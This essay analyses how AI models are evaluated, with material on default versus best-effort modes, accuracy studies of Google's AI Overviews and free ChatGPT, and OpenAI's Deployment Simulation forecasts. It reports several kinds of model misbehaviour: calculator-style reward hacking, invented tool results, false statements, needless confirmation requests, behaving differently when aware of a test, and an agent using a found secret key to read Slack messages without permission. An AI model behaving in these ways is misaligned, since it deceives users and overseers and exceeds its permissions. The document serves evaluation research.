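Many evaluators are limited more by time than by money. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 update on 6 August 2026, Astra four weeks later, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after that. A LessWrong post on the Astra card warns that the next version, GPT-6.1, already existed and that most of its training could take less than a week. A two-month test could finish after people have moved on to another model.

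If an attack takes two months of computation, though, an attacker also has to wait two months after release unless they find a way to speed it up. An evaluator who starts before release and works at the same speed should get the result first. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can then add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer can't do either once people have downloaded the weights, so one who plans to publish them has a much stronger reason to finish the long tests beforehand.

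Evaluators can shorten some runs by dividing the work among many agents, as OpenAI did with Astra. They can also start a model partway through a long task and see whether it can complete each stage. Success at every stage wouldn't prove that the model could finish the whole attack unaided, because errors build up over a long run. But it would be a good reason to strengthen safeguards without waiting for the full test.

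### When readers mistake the score for the product

A high best-effort score can mislead people who want to know what they will get from a model, as Luna's score at max on the Rails tickets would have. The problem is worse when an evaluator has adjusted the score for caution. Astra's 90% on the laboratory questions counts refusals as successes, so it includes answers that no user ever received.

This is a labelling problem, and evaluators can reduce it by publishing the mode, the budget, the number of attempts and how refusals were treated next to the score. These labels often disappear when the score is quoted in a headline or leaderboard. But a developer who replaced the best-effort result with an average for that reason would hide the figure that matters most for severe misuse. Publishing a second figure for the people who use the product is better.

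## Why test the mode most people get?

In ordinary use an assistant mostly does harm in small amounts, such as a wrong date or a piece of bad tax advice. These harms add up, so the total depends on how often each mode answers as well as how often it goes wrong. Suppose an assistant gives N outputs, mode m gives a share w(m) of them, and a fraction h(m) of that mode's outputs do harm. The expected number of harmful outputs is:

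N × Σ w(m) × h(m)

In the invented three-mode assistant, fast mode gave 90% of the outputs, and 8% of its answers were false. Cutting that rate to 7% would prevent 9,000 false answers per million outputs across all modes, while eliminating every false answer in max mode would prevent only 200.

The most-used mode contributes most of the harm unless harm rates differ more between modes than usage does. Max mode gave 1% of the outputs, so to produce as many false answers as fast mode, it would need an error rate 90 times as high, which is impossible because fast mode's rate is already 8%. This argument doesn't apply to cyberattacks, because fast mode may never succeed at them.

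OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *AI in Psychotherapy* points out that, with 900 million weekly users, this comes to 630,000 people. An evaluator who wants to know how ChatGPT responds to them has to test the modes they use, which for most of them is presumably a free default.

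### A consumption basket for AI

The economist Tyler Cowen has proposed measuring AI progress by everyday use. In a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, he notes that many evaluations seek out hard problems, such as those from the Mathematical Olympiad, while people mostly use AI for relatively easy ones, such as homework or travel plans. Economists track living standards with a basket of the things people buy. Cowen suggests a similar basket of the things people do with AI, weighted by the time they spend on each use or, better, by what they would pay for it.

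He expects this measure to show much faster progress since 2022 than many other evaluations do, and slower progress from now on. He argues that once a model answers a routine legal question correctly, a better model can't improve much on that answer.

Both of his weights have drawbacks. If the evaluator weights by time, a mode that answers in a second may count for less than one that takes minutes, even if both settle the same question. Weighting by willingness to pay favors richer people, so the uses of poorer people, many of them on free plans, would count for little.

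The basket of requests also changes, as Cowen acknowledges. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on everyday requests from 90% to 95% and on very hard ones from 5% to 45%. If 98% of requests are everyday ones, the average rises by 5.7 points. If the improvement leads people to bring more hard problems, until these make up 20% of requests, the same model raises the average by 12 points under the new weights. Both figures are correct, so evaluators have to say which basket they use.

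Justin Miller and Wenjia Tang took a step towards such a basket in research that Miller describes in the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* They grouped the 100 most common tasks in a large set of prompts to Anthropic's Claude into six uses. Of these six, no major benchmark tested reviewing someone's work or putting data in order, although reviewing work was the second most common.

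Cowen and Miller discuss only how to choose prompts, so a researcher could run a perfectly representative set of prompts at max effort and still learn little about the responses free users get.

### Testing Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are an extreme case of a default. A Gemini model writes these summaries from web pages, and they appear above the ordinary search results. Google, not the user, decides which searches get one. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) calls them arguably the most widely encountered deployment of generative AI, with over 2 billion users.

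The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how accurate Google's AI Overviews were. Oumi used SimpleQA, the same set of factual questions on which several models gave more false answers as they reasoned longer. Its software typed each question into Google and took a screenshot of the Overview, and GPT-5 judged whether the Overview contained the right answer. According to the Times article, which appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, Oumi analysed 4,326 searches in each of two rounds. Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them to Gemini 3.

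Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), reports the February result for only 1,609 questions, or 37% of the set. When no Overview appeared, the software waited a minute and tried again several times. It kept only questions whose citations all pointed to specific passages it could find. On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, a gain of about eight questions. Gemini 3 probably did do better, but the evidence is weaker than two rounds of 4,326 searches would suggest.

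Testing the product instead of the model alone made a large difference. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked alone, and Google says AI Overviews do better because they draw on its search engine. Someone who tested only the model might have put the product's error rate about three times too high, though this comparison is rough because the error rates for the model and the product come from different tests.

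Google's spokesman, Ned Adriance, objected that SimpleQA itself contains errors and that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Webb replied to the first objection that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on a smaller version that Google has checked. That is only partly reassuring, because three points would be a third of a 9% error rate.

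His reply doesn't address the second point, because the checked version uses the same kind of question. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that OpenAI included a question in SimpleQA only if at least one AI model had got it wrong, and that OpenAI designed the set for models without internet access. Ordinary searches may therefore be easier. They may also be harder in other ways, since each SimpleQA question has one short answer that somebody can look up, and many questions people ask about their health or money do not.

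Other studies suggest that how often Google shows an Overview depends heavily on the choice of questions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Only 13.7% produced an Overview, rising to 26.6% for searches about health. About three quarters of all the searches had three words or fewer. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions, with a median length of 31 words, and got an Overview for 96.4%. The five months between the tests may explain some of the difference, but Google also seems to treat long questions differently. In the spring test, trending searches phrased as questions produced an Overview 64.7% of the time.

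The three studies also checked whether the cited pages supported what the Overviews claimed. The pages supported 67% of the claims in Oumi's February test and 89% of those for the trending searches. For the health questions, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the pages supported 57% of the statements with a citation. Differences in method probably explain part of this range, because Oumi compared each claim with short passages, while Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used whole pages. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't mention it.

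Agnoli and colleagues graded the content of the Overviews against criteria that physicians had written, and the Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They did worse on completeness (21.6%) than on accuracy (54.2%). For some questions, the physicians had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to watch for, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions contained it. Cowen believes the best models already answer everyday questions about as well as anyone could wish, but these results suggest that the answers people get without choosing a model can be much worse, at least for long health questions.

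### From 9% to tens of millions an hour

The Times article combined the 9% error rate with Google's 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The arithmetic is simple. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. To get from the test to that number, though, one has to assume several things:

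- Every search produces an Overview. Trending searches produced one 13.7% of the time in the spring. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports estimates of about 43% and 48% from two analytics companies in July.
- Overviews go wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA questions. Nobody outside Google has the data to check this.
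- The questions that Oumi dropped would have had the same error rate as the ones it kept.
- GPT-5 judged the answers correctly, and so did the people who wrote the answer key.
- Each wrong answer counts as one error, whether or not anybody reads it or believes it. The article opens with a man whom Google told that there were no credible reports of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death. Directly below, he saw a headline about it.

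The first two assumptions matter most. This table shows wrong answers per hour under different versions of them. The 3% and 1% error rates are invented, to show what would follow if ordinary searches were easier than SimpleQA.

| Share of searches with an Overview | 9% wrong | 3% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million | 5.7 million |
| 48% | 25 million | 8.2 million | 2.7 million |
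| 13.7% | 7.0 million | 2.3 million | 0.8 million |

The highest figure is about 65 times the lowest, so "tens of millions" is a guess at the scale of the problem, not a measurement. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a lower estimate of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. It assumes a 9% error rate and an Overview on half of all searches.

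Despite this uncertainty, even the lowest figure in the table comes to about 19 million wrong answers a day, which is a good reason to test Overviews. But the study doesn't show that people would be better informed without them because, as The Decoder points out, it didn't compare Overviews with the ordinary search results, which also contain mistakes. The harm Overviews add is the number of people they mislead minus the number who would have been wrong anyway.

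### The same model in an app and through an API

Evaluators usually test a model through its API, the interface that developers use, and send each question with no history attached. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares this method, which it calls offline evaluation, with what it calls field evaluation, in which real users ask the questions through their own accounts.

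The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant pasted 13 prompts into the chatbot and copied the answers back into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, and four came from standard benchmarks of knowledge and ethics. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly through the API to the models the participants had used, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

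The users' answers varied more than the API's on all nine recommendation prompts, by three measures. When the prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers but 35% of the users', and Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%. On one multiple-choice medical question, different users received all four possible answers.

More variety is fine in a list of companies but more worrying in answers about medicine. But Wang and colleagues deliberately picked benchmark questions that the models already answered in varying ways through the API, so four such questions can't show how much a whole benchmark score would change.

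The researchers ran 514 knowledge questions through the API with ten simulated users, adding either earlier conversations or a description of the person. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for the simulated users than in any of its ordinary runs. The variation between simulated users was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. For 23% of the questions, adding earlier conversations led GPT-4o mini to give at least one answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary runs. Some of these new answers are due to chance, since ten more ordinary runs would also have produced a few.

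Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to personalisation, because both chatbots can use stored information about a user. That is probably part of the explanation, but a chat app may also add its own instructions to every request, and the comparison with real users can't separate the two effects. Either way, an evaluator who selects the right model and effort setting through the API may still not be testing what users of the app receive.

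The experiment used a realistic mode but not realistic prompts, because participants pasted in questions the researchers had written. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this falls short of authentic use. Tests built from real conversations come closer to it.

### What studies of free versions have found

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked free versions of ChatGPT whether research had supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals, repeating every question ten times. Accuracy was 76.5% with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and 80% with GPT-5 mini in 2025. According to Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4% of the false hypotheses and was consistently right about only 73% of the statements.

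The paper adjusts the 80% for guessing. A coin toss would get half the answers right, and 80% is 60% of the way from there to a perfect score. But a coin toss is too low a standard for these questions. If ChatGPT got just 16.4% of the false hypotheses right and still reached 76.5% overall, at least 72% of the hypotheses must have been true. Answering "true" every time would have scored at least 72%. The free versions may therefore have been even worse at this task than the D grade suggests.

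The task is also unusual. Few people ask a chatbot to guess the outcome of a marketing study, so the 20% error rate is a poor estimate of how often free users get false answers.

The difference between free and paid versions has more serious consequences in mental health. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of ChatGPT on its website in August 2025. They wrote 79 prompts showing symptoms of psychosis and 79 ordinary ones for comparison. Clinicians rated each response as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

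The researchers found that the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic prompts as for the ordinary ones in the free version. They were 14 times as high with GPT-4o and 9 times as high with GPT-5 Auto, the paid default at the time. A ratio of odds usually sounds larger than the difference in frequency. If 2% of the responses to ordinary prompts had received a worse rating, odds 43 times as high would mean about 47% for the psychotic prompts, or about 23 times as many.

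The estimates for the free version and GPT-5 Auto are imprecise, and their ranges overlap slightly, but GPT-5 Auto still did clearly better in a direct comparison. No version was reliable. According to the JAMA Network's summary of *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor. If so, the people who most need a good answer may also be the least able to pay for one. However, the free version tested was the one anyone could open without an account. Signed-in free users already had access to GPT-5, so they may have received better answers.

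A paid model doesn't always give better answers than a free one. *Artificial Intelligence in Plastic Surgery Education* reports that the free GPT-5.2 averaged 84.8% on a plastic surgery examination and the paid GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 87.0%. That difference could easily be chance, and the free version's answers were more consistent from run to run. Testing only Pro would have given a nearly accurate estimate of the free version's score on this examination, but the psychosis study shows why it would be unwise to assume this in general.

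In *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) compared three OpenAI models on 1,320 simulated health conversations. GPT-5.2's thinking version, which Scherr treats as the paid tier, wrote 423 words on average, against 305 for the standard chat version and 227 for the older GPT-4o. It also scored above the three-model average on all six kinds of bias in the study. The bias result is weak evidence because a small language model assigned the scores, and its ratings for things as different as repetition and religious bias rose and fell almost together, which suggests that it wasn't distinguishing between them. Scherr also used the API and warns that responses in the app may differ.

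### Results that soon go out of date

A common objection to such studies is that companies replace free versions quickly. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had issued at least two newer versions of ChatGPT by the time the psychosis study appeared in a journal in March 2026. The researchers wrote that peer-reviewed work could not keep up. The problem is worse when researchers start with an old model. *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination* tested GPT-3.5 as ChatGPT's free version alongside Claude Opus 4, a far newer model. It found that the paid GPT-4o scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-3.5.

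In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of each test, using an index on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. They estimated the test date for most papers. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

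Testing a model weaker than the best available is a flaw in a paper about what AI can do, but not necessarily in one about what people receive, because free users don't get the best model either. The second kind of paper should test the default model on the date of the test. GPT-3.5 also fails this standard once free users have a different default.

Companies replace the strongest mode as quickly as the default, so testing it instead wouldn't keep results from going out of date. The better response is to date each result and repeat the test, as Oumi did when it put the same questions to Google's AI Overviews before and after the move to Gemini 3. A quick test that evaluators can rerun whenever the default changes may be more useful than a thorough one that takes a year to publish.

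Some modes also keep running on old models for longer than one would expect. Willison (2026) noted in April that ChatGPT's voice mode still used a model from the GPT-4o era, whose stated knowledge cutoff was April 2024. Anyone who assumed that OpenAI had replaced the old model everywhere would have been wrong about which model voice users were getting.

### Unusual questions and sweeping conclusions

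Google's complaint about SimpleQA applies to nearly all of these studies. Researchers' prompts tend to be longer or stranger than what people type, so the error rate on them is not the error rate in ordinary use. The prompts can still be used to compare modes. If one mode does much worse than another on the same questions, as the free version did on prompts with signs of psychosis, the developer has a problem to look into even if such prompts are rare. If the harm is serious, it may be enough to know that the default mode produces it at all.

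The remaining objection is that people take a free version's result as a limit of AI in general, and some do. Washington State University's release is headlined "AI gets a D", and in it Mesut Cicek, the study's lead author, suggests that artificial general intelligence may be further off than some predict. A test of GPT-5 mini can't support that conclusion, because stronger models were available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited frame their conclusions as being about "AI" rather than the models tested. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off.

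Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says OpenAI's free voice mode can fumble a very simple question while its most expensive coding agent spends an hour restructuring a program. People who know only the voice mode therefore form the opposite idea of what AI can do from people who know only the coding agent.

Misreadings can also exaggerate the harm. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily*, puts incorrect or unsupported answers at "about 9-15% of search results". Oumi's finding was much narrower, covering only wrong answers to benchmark questions when an Overview appeared.

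Testing a stronger mode wouldn't prevent such mistakes, because readers would then credit the free version with abilities it lacks. A narrower headline, such as "Free ChatGPT misjudges a fifth of business hypotheses", would help more. It is duller than "AI gets a D", but nobody could mistake it for a verdict on every model.

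## Can past conversations predict how a new model will behave?

The company that runs an AI assistant can see what people ask it, while outside researchers have to guess. But the company must decide whether to release a new model before the public has used it. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for predicting a new model's behavior by having it write the next reply in conversations that people had with an older model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release. They work at OpenAI and were testing their own method, but they report its failures in detail.

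### Replaying a conversation

The method has six steps:

1. The evaluator picks user messages at random from recent traffic, giving every message the same chance.
2. For each message, the evaluator keeps the conversation up to that point and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. The new model writes a reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The evaluator then settles the list of categories and writes fixed instructions for a grading model.
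5. The grading model counts the replies in each category, and their share of all replies is the forecast.
6. After release, the grading model follows the same instructions on real traffic from the new model, and the evaluator compares the two rates.

For example, if 40 of 200,000 regenerated replies contain harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 replies. Because every message has the same chance of selection, users who send more messages have more influence on the forecast.

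The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how the user would have responded or whether a problem would have grown over several turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. OpenAI first removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it improve its models with their data. The forecasts covered GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with GPT-5 supplying the conversations for the first. Those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

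GPT-5 Thinking, at high effort, graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate, or harmful responses to vulnerable people, such as encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly involve dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

### More misbehaviour or less?

A developer about to release a model first wants to know which problems will become more common. OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues could compare the two methods in 27 cases, covering nine categories of forbidden content in each of three releases.

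In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

The difficult prompts failed to predict six of the larger changes, three of them in extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation still did better, but only by nine correct predictions out of ten to seven.

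These counts also don't capture the simulation's advantage in finding new problems and estimating rates for ordinary use. A set of prompts on which older models failed can show whether a new model still fails on them, but it may miss problems elsewhere, and its scores have to be converted to give a rate for ordinary use. Williams and colleagues fitted a conversion formula to past releases, and it predicted that GPT-5.4 would help with non-violent crime in 0.7 replies per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

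### Assuming that nothing changes

A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The table compares the two approaches for six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. The rate for GPT-5.2 is also the no-change forecast.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
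| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did very well on tool results, where it predicted that the rate would triple. But it predicted large falls in harassment, false statements and browser misuse, and all three rose.

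OpenAI's plain-language account of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2 also has a median error of about 1.5. The simulation was closer in 11 categories and the no-change forecast in nine.

To compare them formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome:

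score = −[ q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p) ]

Here p is the forecast rate, q is the real one, and a lower score is better. Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation scored slightly worse than the assumption of no change. The study therefore does not support the hypothesis that simulation is more accurate overall.

This score gives common misbehaviour much more influence than rare misbehaviour, because it multiplies ln p by the real rate. The simulation's forecast for false statements was too low by a factor of 2.5, which hurt its score relative to the simpler forecast more than a 21-fold error on browser misuse did. Its success with tool results almost offset the loss. A developer who cares most about a rare and serious harm may reasonably weigh the errors differently.

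Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. It was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Large changes are what a developer most needs to know about. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and a forecast of no change is necessarily off by at least a factor of 1.5 in those 11 categories. A developer who sees a large predicted rise still has to ask whether it is real or a fault in the simulation.

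The team registered its first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore could not fit either set to the outcomes, but a developer deciding in March would have had only the first.

The first set beat the difficult prompts by a margin that chance would produce about 13% of the time. For the second set, the figure was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% after the team corrected a mistake in its estimates from the difficult prompts. The team also corrected a copying error that had made the cheap forecast look worse than it was. The results favor simulation over difficult prompts for estimating rates, but the evidence is fairly weak.

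### Calculator hacking

The forecast with the 21-fold error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its developers intended. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

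To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from its own period of use and one from GPT-5.2's. The simulated rates for the first set should match the real ones, so any gap must come from an unrealistic simulation or from noise. The difference between the simulated rates for the two sets shows how much changes in what people asked affected the rates.

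Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and ChatGPT's own, which they say they have since removed. Tools are harder to reproduce because a web search in April may return different results from the same search in January.

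OpenAI later changed how it uses the forecasts. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it simulated the new GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 on the same kind of traffic and compared the results. If the simulation underestimates both models' rates by half, the ratio between them is still right, but an error that affects one model more than the other makes the ratio wrong.

The comparison predicted about the same amount of forbidden content overall, but 40% more sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad responses about mental health. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing several categories. That rule would flag about one in ten categories on average even if nothing had really changed, so a single flagged category is weak evidence.

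The median gap between simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 fell to a factor of 1.2, which suggests the simulation had become more realistic. This doesn't show that the forecasts for Sol were right. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation so much since making them.

The automated audit has a better record on calculator hacking than the rate forecast. When Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned about it before release. This is only one success, because calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, and the case was fairly easy because the behaviour was common in GPT-5.1. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so it doesn't cover the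 severe and very rare failures that other tests are designed to find.

### When people change what they ask

A replayed conversation shows what someone asked the old model. If a new model can do more, people may give it different tasks. They may also ask about different things because of the season, the news or a new feature in the app.

For GPT-5.4, these shifts mattered less than the faults in the simulation. Williams and colleagues also compared weekly rates and found that, for a typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. They had sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones may give better forecasts. The evidence is confounded because OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions while the models were in use.

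Changing which users get which mode can also change the mix of questions a model receives. The GPT-5.2 forecasts used conversations from 12 November to 9 December 2025, when the router was still sending some free users' questions to reasoning models. That stopped on 11 December, the day the sample of GPT-5.2's real traffic begins. From then on, the Thinking model probably received a different mix of questions, even if users kept asking ChatGPT the same things.

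Some of the GPT-5.2 forecasts were far too low. The simulation predicted that 6.2 replies per 100,000 would help with violent wrongdoing, and the real rate was 24.9. For self-harm, it predicted 1.3, and the real rate was 5.0. The router may have had nothing to do with these errors, but the reassuring result for GPT-5.4 doesn't rule out a connection, because both samples in that comparison date from after the router was removed. Forecasting one mode's behaviour from its past traffic assumes that the mode will keep receiving the same kinds of conversation.

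### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Replaying real conversations may also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Such a model may behave better than it would with a real user, or worse if it treats the test as having no consequences. OpenAI writes that this awareness has already affected alignment test results for current models.

Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of GPT-5.2 at work as either real use or evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, which included public and private benchmarks, tests of capability and tests of alignment, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

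The cues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

This shows that someone reading the record could recognise a test, but not that GPT-5.2 noticed one while it was working. To check whether it had, the researchers searched its reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation. Such statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the runs in two groups of alignment tests. Reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor it appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of those runs. The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on every measure. A model may also notice a test without writing that it has, and a search of its reasoning would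 miss this.

Because this advantage comes from the prompts, an evaluator could replay the same conversations at maximum effort and the test would probably still be hard to recognise. The results would no longer estimate what users receive, but they might show the model's most deliberate behaviour more accurately than an artificial test would.

### A public substitute

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so nobody else can repeat the main study. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public set of a million conversations. Its creators collected them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

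Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations, had recent models write a new final reply to each, and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

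That is a good result for conversations that are two or three years old and come from people who knew strangers might read them. The conversations are also short. About two thirds contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Even so, when GPT-5.1 regenerated the replies, it showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although much older models wrote the original replies.

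Outside researchers have a further disadvantage because companies don't show them a model's full reasoning, which often reveals whether a false statement was deliberate. Sheahan and Carroll found that when the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour grew from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as misreporting the results of tools. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors there at about 37 times those in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 times across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six, so they probably averaged the errors differently. They also found a significant gap on a second measure. It makes sense that short chats from 2023 reveal little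 about long tasks with tools.

Anyone can use WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

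The agreement is surprising, because ordinary chats and invented emergencies have little in common. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may partly measure everyday faults, such as agreeing too readily or handling uncertainty badly. If so, a good score on either is limited evidence about rare, serious misconduct. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although a second OpenAI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order.

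An outside tester could run WildChat conversations through any mode a company offers, including the default. But the comparison with real traffic covered OpenAI's reasoning models, so the method's accuracy for a fast mode is unknown. The comparison also used the company's full production safeguards, which a tester working through the API may not get.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, because the model might do the damage that the evaluator is trying to predict.

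Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the results of the new agent's tool calls. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool results and read-only versions of some online services. If a command needed only the code, the second model could run it and return the real result.

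A judge then saw a real run and a simulated one side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so a different kind might find flaws that this one missed.

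OpenAI used the method on GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. On 54,218 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the flagged Astra runs, a user had asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages, though nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted it to take the key. Astra had fewer flags overall, but it searched for login credentials more often than Sol did.

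Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem here than in the ChatGPT study. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, against 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of that gap may be due to the models rather than the simulation, because a mixture of models produced the original runs. OpenAI therefore puts more weight on its side-by-side test, in which the judge mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time. It also found that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in real and simulated traffic.

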